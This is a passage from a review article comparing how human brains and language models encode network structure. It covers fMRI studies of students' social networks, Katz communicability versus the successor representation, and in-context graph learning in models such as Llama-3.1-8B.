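A viewer's own position in a social network can also be related to their brain activity. In *In-degree centrality in a social network is linked to coordinated neural activity* (Baek, Hyon and colleagues, 2022), 63 members of a network of 119 first-year students watched videos in a scanner. Students who were named as a friend by more people had brain responses more similar to their peers'. A difference in brain activity between popular and unpopular viewers could therefore reflect a general difference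 in how they process what they see.

### Distances between Facebook friends

Peer, Hayman and colleagues (2021), in *Brain coding of social network structure*, measured network distances between the people a participant knew, instead of their distances from the participant. They reconstructed each participant's network from Facebook and scanned participants while they thought about people in it. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) showed that differences between activity patterns correlated with network distances in the medial prefrontal cortex and in medial and lateral parietal cortex.

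The researchers then used partial correlations to control for participants' ratings of each person's personality and appearance, and of how close they felt to that person. With these controls, network distance had a distinct effect only in the retrosplenial complex. Personal closeness was associated with the medial parietal cortex, and personality with the medial prefrontal cortex.

This is better evidence for a representation of the network, but partial correlation removes a confound completely only if the ratings measure it perfectly. Suppose a region responds only to personality, and differences in personality correlate at 0.5 with both network distance and the brain patterns. Distance and brain patterns would then correlate at 0.25 even though the region doesn't represent the network. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.7, controlling for them reduces this correlation only to 0.09.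 Peer and colleagues' correction also can't remove influences that participants did not rate, such as memories of events that two friends both attended.

Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists uncover a fascinating fact about social thinking in the brain*, describes a study of real social groups that supports a similar division. One set of brain systems represented how similar other people were to one another, and a different set represented how similar they were to the participant. But the study measured similarity in people's traits, so it is not evidence about friendship networks.

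### Why news does not travel like a random walk

In *Hippocampal Encoding of Abstract Cognitive Maps Supports Navigation in a Real-World Social Network*, Teoh, Son and colleagues (2024) at Brown University asked 187 first-year students in three dormitories to name their friends in the group. They counted two students as friends only if each named the other. The network was small enough to measure completely, but its 17,391 pairs were too many for any student to observe, so students had to guess whether most pairs were friends.

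The same group had earlier modelled people's knowledge of social networks with the successor representation, for example in *Abstract cognitive maps of social network structure aid adaptive inference* (2023). Teoh and colleagues argue that the successor representation describes a traveller, who can be in only one place at a time, better than it describes gossip. It uses transition probabilities, which divide each person's influence among all their friends, but someone who passes news to one friend can still pass it to the others.

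To see the difference, suppose that Ana and Dev are not friends but have some friends in common, and that none of these people has any other friends. Ana has some news, and it has an independent 50% chance of spreading across each friendship.

| Friends in common | Chance that Dev hears the news | Successor representation, γ = 0.5 | Katz communicability, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.167 | 0.010 |
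| 2 | 44% | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.167 | 0.043 |

A random walk that starts at Ana goes to one of the mutual friends, then to Dev or back to Ana with equal probability. Adding mutual friends therefore does not bring Dev closer to Ana in the successor representation. It does in Katz communicability, because each additional friend adds another route between them.

Katz communicability is still not an accurate model of gossip. It counts routes that return to people who have already heard the news, and it keeps growing with each new route, whereas the probability of hearing the news cannot exceed 1. But it does reflect the number of routes, and its predictions differ from those of the successor representation because students differ in how many friends they have.

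### Guessing who is friends with whom

To find out which measure fits people's knowledge better, Teoh and colleagues asked 100 of the students about friendships among 30 others. The students were right 84% of the time. This overstates their knowledge if most pairs were not friends, because always answering "no" would then also score well. Their d-prime of 0.99 is a better measure, and means they could tell a randomly chosen pair of friends from a pair of non-friends about 76% of the time.

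Students were more likely to wrongly believe that two people were friends if the two were close in the network. Similarly, listeners in the sequence experiments accepted transitions within a community even though they had never heard them.

Both models reproduced this pattern, but Katz communicability fitted better. The successor representation's BIC was 100 points higher on average, and the difference favoured Katz by at least 10 points for 93 of the 100 students. These numbers probably overstate the evidence for Katz, because the BIC treats a student's answers as independent. Each person appeared in many of the pairs, so a mistaken belief about one popular student could affect many answers.

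Teoh and colleagues also had to assume what each student had observed. In their models, students were less likely to know about a friendship the further they were from it in the network. But a student who lives next door to two people who are friends may know about their friendship without being close to either of them in the network.

The later version of this work, published in PNAS in 2026, compared four models instead of two. According to Engstrom's summary, *How Does the Brain Create Social Network Maps?*, the models differed in how they weighted links and whether they used only the shortest path or combined several indirect ones. Katz communicability again fitted best, for judgments about both friendship and how news would spread.

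A simpler rule based on social distance and popularity might explain people's judgments about how news spreads nearly as well as Katz communicability. Brown University (2025) describes a study in which 100 of about 200 first-year students judged whether news from one person would reach another. They successfully used social distance and popularity to predict where gossip would go. Katz communicability increases with popularity and decreases with distance, so it would match such judgments even if students never combined paths through the network. Judging by the number of participants, some of these students may also have been in Teoh's study, in which case the two results are not independent.

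### From the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex

In the 2024 paper, 43 students viewed photographs of 22 network members in the scanner. Activity patterns in the anterior hippocampus were more similar for pairs of people with higher Katz communicability (p = 0.030), but the successor representation did not predict this similarity (p = 0.31). In the primary visual cortex, the control region, pattern similarity was related to neither measure.

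The preprint *Medial temporal lobe encodes cognitive maps of real-world social networks* (2025) instead places the map of long-range connections in the entorhinal cortex. The PNAS version narrows this to the right entorhinal cortex and suggests that the right anterior hippocampus may encode the ties that people observe directly. Engstrom lists six regions of interest: the anterior hippocampus, posterior hippocampus and entorhinal cortex on each side of the brain.

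All three versions appear to concern the same network of 187 students, so the later papers are not independent replications of the first. The main result moved from one region to its neighbour, which suggests that the location depends on choices in the analysis. With six regions and four models, there are 24 possible comparisons, so an isolated result on one side of the brain needs confirmation in a second network. Garvert and colleagues support the entorhinal account, having found that responses there also followed communicability in people who had learned an artificial graph of objects.

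In the 2024 analysis, similar patterns in the anterior hippocampus for two people predicted that a student would expect news to travel between them (p = 0.028). The relation was stronger in students whose hippocampal patterns followed Katz communicability more closely (p = 0.014). The PNAS version reports the corresponding result for the right entorhinal cortex.

The preprint also links stronger entorhinal encoding to "brokering connections that improve cohesion" in students' communities. It claims that the encoding "aids" brokering, but a correlation across students doesn't show that one causes the other. Sociable students might both learn the network better and introduce more people to each other.

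A match to Katz communicability does not establish a spectral signature either. Katz communicability gives the most weight to the eigenvector that defines eigenvector centrality, a measure of popularity. The entorhinal result could therefore come mostly from popularity, which Parkinson and colleagues had already found reflected in other brain regions. To test for a signature, the researchers could remove this eigenvector from the model and see whether the eigenvectors that separate groups of friends still predict the patterns.

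### Mistakes that come true

*Errors in social network knowledge predict how ties evolve in the future* describes a network of 196 students over a year. Students' mistaken beliefs that two people were friends predicted new friendships between them at nearly three times the chance rate, and failures to recognise a friendship predicted its end at a little over 1.2 times chance. These predictions worked up to six months ahead. Infobae's *El cerebro puede predecir nuevas amistades hasta seis meses antes* (2026) reports that *Science Advances* published the study, which surveyed the students six times between October and May.

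The preprint interprets the errors as an adaptive process that anticipates how the network will change. But a learner who only blurs the present network would also predict some future friendships, because people with many friends in common often become friends. The preprint reports that simple rules, such as expecting two friends of the same person to become friends, do not fully explain students' success, and that students also use long-range ties. This supports the idea that students have a blurred map of the network, but the map need not have developed to predict the future.

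Some judgments counted as mistakes may have been correct. Infobae reports that the researchers counted a friendship only when both people reported it. If one person forgot to name the other in November, an observer who correctly noticed their friendship would have been marked wrong, and would then have appeared to predict the friendship when both named each other in spring. Excluding pairs in which either person had named the other in November would remove this problem.

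People who are good at identifying the communities in their social network seem to be the ones who later become influential, according to Brown University's *Clear understanding of social connections propels strivers up the social ladder* (2025).

Outside the university, beliefs about families and religions can produce other errors. Columbia University's *How we misread the social world and why that matters* describes research in which people were 33 percentage points more accurate about ties between unrelated people than about ties between relatives, because they assumed that relatives must be close. Most also overestimated how densely connected their communities were. A blurred map would also add links, but it would not explain why kinship makes people less accurate.

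### Networks that people learn in the laboratory

Teaching people an invented network removes many of these confounds. In *Neural encoding of novel social networks*, Schwyck, Du and colleagues (2022) designed a network in which a person's position was unrelated to the other social information that usually accompanies it. Participants were not members of the network, so their own friendships could not affect the result. Activity in brain regions associated with visual attention and with thinking about other minds still reflected how central each person was. Parkinson's centrality result is therefore unlikely to come entirely from familiarity or liking.

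In *The Neural Representational Space of Social Memory* (Dziura and Thompson, 2019), participants learned a social network by watching pairs of faces. The better a participant had learned how close the network's members were to each other, the more strongly that closeness matched the similarity between the brain patterns for those members in the left temporoparietal junction, the left fusiform gyrus and part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Researchers associate these areas with social cognition, which raises the question of whether people learn social graphs differently from other graphs.

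In *Functional brain network architecture supporting the learning of social networks in humans*, Tompson and colleagues compared how people learn a social network and a non-social graph. Participants responded more slowly when they crossed between communities in both, which shows that they had learned the communities. When people learned the social network, the hippocampus and temporoparietal junction had stronger functional connectivity at these crossings than inside communities, meaning that their activity rose and fell more closely with that of other regions. This suggests that social material recruits additional regions, but it does not show that the brain encodes the graph differently.

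Films offer a compromise between real and invented networks, since all viewers see the same interactions between people they have never met. Kwon (2025) modelled the relationships in a film as a graph with positive and negative links. Brain patterns reflected this graph while people watched and later rated the relationships. The patterns had more dimensions in the medial prefrontal cortex than in the posterior superior temporal sulcus. *Neural geometry of social knowledge emerging from observed social interactions* (2026) also addresses how the brain turns passing interactions into several kinds of structured knowledge.

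People can also infer friendships without representing the network at all. Son, Bhandari and FeldmanHall (2021), in *Cognitive maps of social features enable flexible inference in social networks*, ran three behavioural studies with 328 people. In the first, 50 people learned networks of 11 individuals and 15 friendships, then arranged the individuals by social closeness. Whether individuals belonged to the same club influenced participants' representation of the network when the experimenters had said that clubs predicted friendship, but not when they had said that clubs were a poor guide.

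In the second study, 84 people learned a network of 12 individuals, along with each one's hobby and college subject. They then guessed who would befriend unfamiliar transfer students. They favoured pairs who shared a hobby or subject, but on average they gave no more weight to the more predictive one. Only people whose memory of the original network already relied on the more predictive feature gave it more weight.

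Son and colleagues conclude that some people learn a map of relations between features, such as which subjects' students tend to be friends, as well as using the simple rule that similar people make friends. This matters for the Brown field data because students there also knew one another's courses, clubs and dormitories. Judgments that appear to depend on many paths through the network could partly depend on these features instead.

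The group next studied how people turn knowledge of individual friendships into a map of the network. According to Brown University (2024), people start building the map as they learn who is friends with whom. Son, the lead author, told the Carney Institute for Brain Science (2024) that people create "fuzzy mental maps" and that during sleep their minds simulate how information flows between people, as if walking around the network.

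The evidence for replay here comes from computational models of what people had learned, not from recordings of neurons firing in sequence. But replay would solve a problem for theories of graph learning such as the maximum-entropy model, in which memory errors reflect a graph's structure only because successive items are close on it. If learners see friendships in random order, the same errors would link members of the network at random. A mental walk from friend to friend could supply the missing sequence. Researchers could test this by teaching two groups the same friendships, one in random order and one along a random walk. The random-order group's map should depend more on a night's sleep.

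## Language models and other trained networks compared with people

If smooth graph codes follow from the statistics of a random walk, systems other than brains should develop them too. Artificial neural networks are good for testing this because researchers can record every unit and switch off any part. Some of the closest matches to a graph's eigenvectors so far come from language models, although it is unclear what the models use these codes for.

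### Networks that predict the next item

Schapiro and colleagues' 2013 paper on the community graph already included a simulation of a network trained on the sequence. A calculation for the simplest kind of predictive network shows why such training can produce communities. The network passes the current item through linear hidden units to predict the next item, and training minimises the squared error. It can reproduce the transition matrix exactly with 15 hidden units, but with fewer, it minimises the error by keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

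Three hidden units are enough for the constant pattern and the two eigenvectors that separate the communities. From a boundary item, the network then outputs 0.17 for each interior item of the same community and 0.07 for the item across the border, although the true probability is 0.25 for both. It outputs 0.14 for the other boundary item of the same community, which never comes next. (A linear network's outputs are not strictly probabilities, and some are slightly negative.)

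This network would show cross-cluster surprisal because it has too few hidden units, even though it never confuses the order of items. Limited capacity is therefore another possible source of the blur that the maximum-entropy model attributes to memory errors.

Two more hidden units would add the most rapidly varying pair of eigenvectors, whose eigenvalue is −0.551, rather than the next-smoothest pair, whose eigenvalue is 0.159, because only the eigenvalue's absolute size matters. A network that predicts one step ahead therefore develops a clean spectral signature only if its capacity is very limited. Averaging predictions over several steps produces this signature more reliably, because the contributions of a negative eigenvalue alternate in sign from step to step and partly cancel.

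More biologically detailed networks can learn the communities too. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity*, a network trained on a graph with communities came to encode that structure in its excitatory synapses. After the same kind of network learned a different complex sequence, its spontaneous activity moved between groups of neurons according to the learned transition probabilities, much as in replay.

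### One new link in a learned order

These networks learn gradually, whereas people can sometimes reorganise what they know after a single new fact. In one experiment, 34 people learned two separate sets of six unfamiliar objects, each ranked by a made-up quality called "brispiness". During training, they compared only objects with adjacent ranks in the same set. In the scanner, they then compared objects of any rank from either set, without feedback. Activity patterns in the parietal and frontal cortex represented each set in order along a line, and the two lines lay on top of each other. A small network trained on the same comparisons arranged the objects in the same way in its hidden layer.

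Participants then spent 20 trials learning that the lowest object in one set outranked the highest in the other. Afterwards, their brain patterns fitted a single line of 12 objects better than two separate levels of six. Some people did not combine the sets and treated the new fact as an exception. The network could reorganise as quickly only after the researchers adapted its usual training procedure.

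The large effect of one link makes sense in terms of eigenvectors. Two unconnected chains have no smooth pattern that orders all 12 objects, but joining them creates one that runs from end to end. The task is only partly comparable to graph learning, though, because participants were told which object ranked higher, and a random walk gives no such direction.

### Words placed on a grid

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Training on large amounts of text sets the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. The weights then stay fixed, but the model can still learn patterns from the text in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

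Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied in-context learning on graphs in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. In a task they call graph tracing, they gave a model a random walk over the grid and measured how much probability it assigned to the current word's neighbours as the next word. They also used a hexagonal grid of 30 words and a ring of 10, for which they showed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

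Park and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available Meta model with about eight billion weights. Each of its 32 layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the prompt. The researchers averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. As the prompt grew longer, the words moved into the shape of the grid. On the ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by about layer 26. Results were similar in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

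The words' ordinary meanings sometimes persisted. When the days of the week were arranged on a ring in scrambled order, the first two components still showed the normal week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict valid neighbours on the new ring. A model can therefore represent a graph and perform well even if something else accounts for most of the differences between its representations of the items.

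### How closely the maps match the eigenvectors

To measure how well activations fit a graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

where W is the adjacency matrix and $h_i$ is the average activation for word i. The energy is low when linked words have similar activations. As the prompt grew, it reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which the researchers took as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions.

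The energy is zero if all words have the same activation, so minimising it gives a non-trivial arrangement only if something keeps the activations apart. Park and colleagues proved that if the activations must spread out by at least a certain amount in each of several directions, and these amounts differ, then the lowest-energy arrangement has the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors as its principal components. The theorem describes what would happen if a model minimised this energy, but does not show that language models do so.

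They also compared the components with the eigenvectors directly, which most of the brain studies have not done. The absolute cosine similarity was about 0.95 for both components on the square grid, 0.94 and 0.93 on the ring, and about 0.75 on the hexagonal grid. A cosine of 0.95 means the eigenvector accounts for 90% of the component's variance across the words, and one of 0.75 means 56%.

The two smoothest eigenvectors of a square grid or a ring are equally smooth, as on the community graph, so these similarities would be better measured by comparing the planes the eigenvectors span than individual eigenvectors. The ring result also comes from an earlier layer, which the researchers chose because the ring was visible there. Even so, the match on the square grid is close, and it cannot come from the words' meanings because their positions were random.

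To test whether the map affects predictions, Park and colleagues changed the last word's position along the first two components to match that of another word. The model's top prediction was then a valid neighbour of the other word 61% of the time on the ring and 57% on the grid, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. Changing three components raised the rates to 77% on the ring and 68% on the grid.

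The model clearly uses information in the components, but that information may not describe the graph as a whole. On a small graph, a position nearly identifies a word. Moving "apple" to the position of "sand" might therefore just make later layers treat it as "sand" and look up the words that followed "sand" earlier.

### Copying as a simpler explanation

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that this kind of lookup is enough for the task. Language models contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In an induction circuit, a previous-token head records which word came before each word. When a word appears again, an induction head finds the words that followed it before and copies them. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" after "apple". On a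 random walk, this always produces a valid step, so the model can do the task without representing the shape of the graph.

Park and colleagues considered a memorisation strategy and rejected it because the model's accuracy did not follow the curve they calculated for that strategy. The curve assumed that the model can use a word perfectly after it has appeared once, or twice in another version. On the hexagonal grid, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was generally below the curve. This rules out perfect copying, but the model could still be copying unreliably.

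Arditi tested the idea on the four-by-four grid by switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would put a total of about 0.20 on the valid ones.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words | Grid visible in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not reported |
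| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No |

The fourth row matters most, because the map was still there even though the model had lost most of its ability to do the task. Having the map is therefore not enough to predict the next word. Good performance without a map would be stronger evidence that the map is a byproduct, but switching off the previous-token heads damaged both the map and performance.

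The map could come from the previous-token heads. If they add some of the previous word's activation to the current one, each word's average activation becomes a mixture of its own activation and those of its neighbours. Arditi started with 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this one step, the first two principal components showed a clear grid.

In the notation used earlier, this step multiplies the vectors by I + P, another filter that scales an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + λ. On the 15-node community graph, the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors account for 14% of the differences between random vectors. One round of mixing raises this share to 49%, and a second would raise it to 80%. A fairly strong spectral signature can therefore appear in a system that has only combined each item with the one before it.

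The square grid also gives a clue about where the map comes from. If its squares are coloured like a chessboard, every step goes from black to white or back, so two neighbouring words never share a possible next word. If the model represented words only by what it predicted after them, the words on black squares would separate from those on white ones, and neighbours would be far apart. Neighbours can end up close if each activation combines the word itself with neighbouring words, which could be the ones that came before it or the ones the model predicts next. The head experiments favour the words that came before, because the grid remained after the loss of the induction heads.

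Arditi acknowledges that this account has gaps. Real attention heads transform the information they move, whereas the simulation just adds it. It is also unclear why the grid becomes visible only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* replicates Park's main finding and tries to reconcile the two accounts.

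Brain imaging can also pick up activity left over from the previous item, so Garvert's and Pudhiyidath's groups analysed responses to items in random order. Park and colleagues measured the language model's activations during the random walk, when the previous word is always a neighbour. A similar test for a language model could follow the walk with the same words in random order. The map should fade as the walk drops out of the averaging window if it comes from mixing with the previous word, but remain if the model has stored positions for the words.

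### Evidence for something beyond copying

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers the graph's structure. They built prompts from 100-token stretches of random walks on a four-by-four grid and a 16-word ring, and varied the proportion of each. Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest:

- The model needed more context for the grid than for the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this as a bias against complex graphs, which take more bits to describe. With only two graphs, any difference between them would look like an effect of complexity. A copier might also learn the ring faster, because a walk on a ring keeps returning to the same few words.
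- The ring became easier to see in the activations as the prompt grew, but the normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828, when a better fit to the graph should have lowered it. Both values are below the 1.07 expected from activations unrelated to the ring, and the change is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076.
- Replacing the last word's late-layer activation with one from a prompt about the other graph almost fully transferred the other graph's predictions. This worked even for links that had never appeared in the receiving prompt. However, those links could have appeared in the prompt that supplied the activation, so the activation may already have contained the copied answers.

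Kowalyshyn and colleagues' most interesting result comes from prompts in which both graphs used the same 16 words in equal proportions. The activations then showed the grid and the ring in orthogonal sets of principal components. The researchers argue that copying alone would produce a single blend of the two graphs. This is plausible, but some components of a blend can still look more like the grid and others more like the ring. Applying Arditi's mixing step to the same prompts would show what to expect from copying alone.

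They also found a direction in activation space that separates the two graphs. Adding it to prompts about the ring moved predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while random directions had almost no effect. One direction worked for many different words, so the model must have some general signal for which graph is in use. But the method was much less effective at raising the probability of specific links absent from the prompt, where knowledge of the whole graph would be most useful.

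The balance between copying and other mechanisms may differ between models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared conventional models with ones that duplicate layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. In their main comparison, removing induction heads impaired learning from examples more in both of these designs than in conventional models. Arditi's and Kowalyshyn's results may therefore not hold for other models, since their experiments used only Llama-3.1-8B.

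### Maps that models struggle to use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use these maps for anything besides continuing the walk. They used Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and OLMo-2-13B, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. All four models developed maps, though not equally well on every graph.

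The first test made a small change to graph tracing. The models reliably predicted valid next words when they continued the walk directly, but did poorly when the walk was in a user's message and the answer came in a separate reply, after a few formatting tokens. Their maps of the graph were about equally good in both cases. Simple copying would explain the difference, because an induction head works by matching the current token to its earlier appearances, and in the second case the current token is a formatting token rather than a word from the graph.

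The second test gave models a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was generally low, reaching about 40% at best on the four-by-four grid.

Even this figure may overstate how much the models used the map. Only eight words on that grid have another word two steps below them, and the prompt gave six of these pairs as examples. Those six pairs contain 12 different words, which leaves only three unused words besides the one in the question. A model that guessed among these three would be right a third of the time.

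Some models were right more than 75% of the time on the smaller grid when Lepori and colleagues listed the coordinates of every word in the prompt, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The activations became less grid-like when the same words appeared in the examples instead of the walk, as expected if the map depends on which word came before.

Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. All four models date from 2025, and later models may not fail in the same way.

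Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, improved performance without retraining by putting up to 32 worked examples in the prompt before the question. Each example had its own random walk, with the words in different places on the graph, followed by the rule and the correct answer. Accuracy rose for Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on all five types of grid they tried. It also rose when the examples came from a different type of graph from the one in the question.

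A simple classifier identified linked words about equally well with or without the worked examples, so the examples did not make the map clearer. But removing the part of the activations that encoded the graph reduced the probability of the correct answer more than removing a random part of the same size, and this difference was greater when the prompt contained worked examples. This is better causal evidence than moving a word to another word's position, because the question was about a relation that never occurred as a single step in the walk.

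Matsutani and colleagues say that the models made only partial use of the map and that other things contributed to the improvement, including learning to eliminate words that had already appeared. Their comparison with a random part of the activations does not show whether the model needed the graph's overall shape or just a record of which words had been next to each other.

### People and models on the same questions

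| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | About 1,600 images of 12 objects (Garvert); 1,500 responses to 15 items (Lynn) | About 1,400 words from a set of 16 (Arditi); 48 to 80 words per walk (Matsutani) |
| What changes | Lasting changes in the brain | Activations within one prompt, with fixed weights |
| After the walk | Graph-like responses the next day (Garvert) | Less grid-like activations later in the same prompt (Lepori) |
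| Use in new tasks | Judging distances, guessing shared properties | Poor at new rules, better after worked examples |
| Borders between communities | Slower responses | No community graph in these studies |

Garvert's participants saw each object about 130 times, Lynn's saw each item about 100 times, and each word appeared about 90 times in Llama-3.1-8B's input. We can infer little from these similar counts about whether people or the model learn more efficiently, because the model had already learned from an enormous amount of text how to find and copy repeated sequences, and people bring a lifetime of experience to the task.

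A more fundamental difference is that the model stores nothing from a prompt after it ends, whereas people's brains still reflected the graph a day later. Tacikowski and colleagues also found that human neurons kept distinguishing linked from unlinked pictures after the sequence became random, a test that language models have yet to pass. A fairer comparison for long-term human memory would be a network that learns a graph by changing its weights, such as the one trained on the community graph.

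Comparing how people and models use what they learn is harder, because they have done different tasks. No participant in the human experiments described earlier had to find the item "two steps below" another on a grid they knew only from a random walk. Mark's participants judged which of two images was closer to a third, and some of them were near chance even after days of training. Giving language models that task would show whether they are worse than people at using a map.

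Still, the trained networks strengthen one part of the case for spectral codes. People, a small simulated network and Llama-3.1-8B can all develop graph-shaped codes from sequences, as we would expect if averaging over nearby items is enough to favour smooth eigenvectors. Because different mechanisms could do this averaging, the resemblance is poor evidence that these systems share one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smooth map may be a side effect of attention heads that record the previous word very precisely, while the maximum-entropy model explains human behaviour by imprecise memory of earlier items.

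Language models differ from people more in their predictions than in their internal codes. On the four-by-four grid, a maximum-entropy learner with the average human value of β = 0.30 would put only about 0.45 of its expectation on valid next words, compared with 0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B. So a system can have a smooth internal map and still make fairly sharp predictions. If the same is true of people, a smooth map in the entorhinal cortex need not be what slows their responses at community borders.

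The community graph would be a good way to study this in language models, because researchers can read the probability of each next word directly. If a model copied all earlier transitions equally, crossings between communities would eventually be no more surprising than other steps. For a learner with the average human β, a crossing would be about 0.6 bits more surprising than a step from the same boundary item into its own community.

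Recency could also mislead researchers here. Suppose the walk returns to a boundary word without having left the community since its last visit. The step it took on that visit must have stayed inside the community, so a model that favours recent transitions would assign a lower probability to a crossing than to a step inside, even if it had learned nothing about communities. The fixed-gap analysis that Lynn and colleagues used for people would not fully remove this effect. Researchers would also need to match crossings and other steps on how recently each particular transition had occurred.
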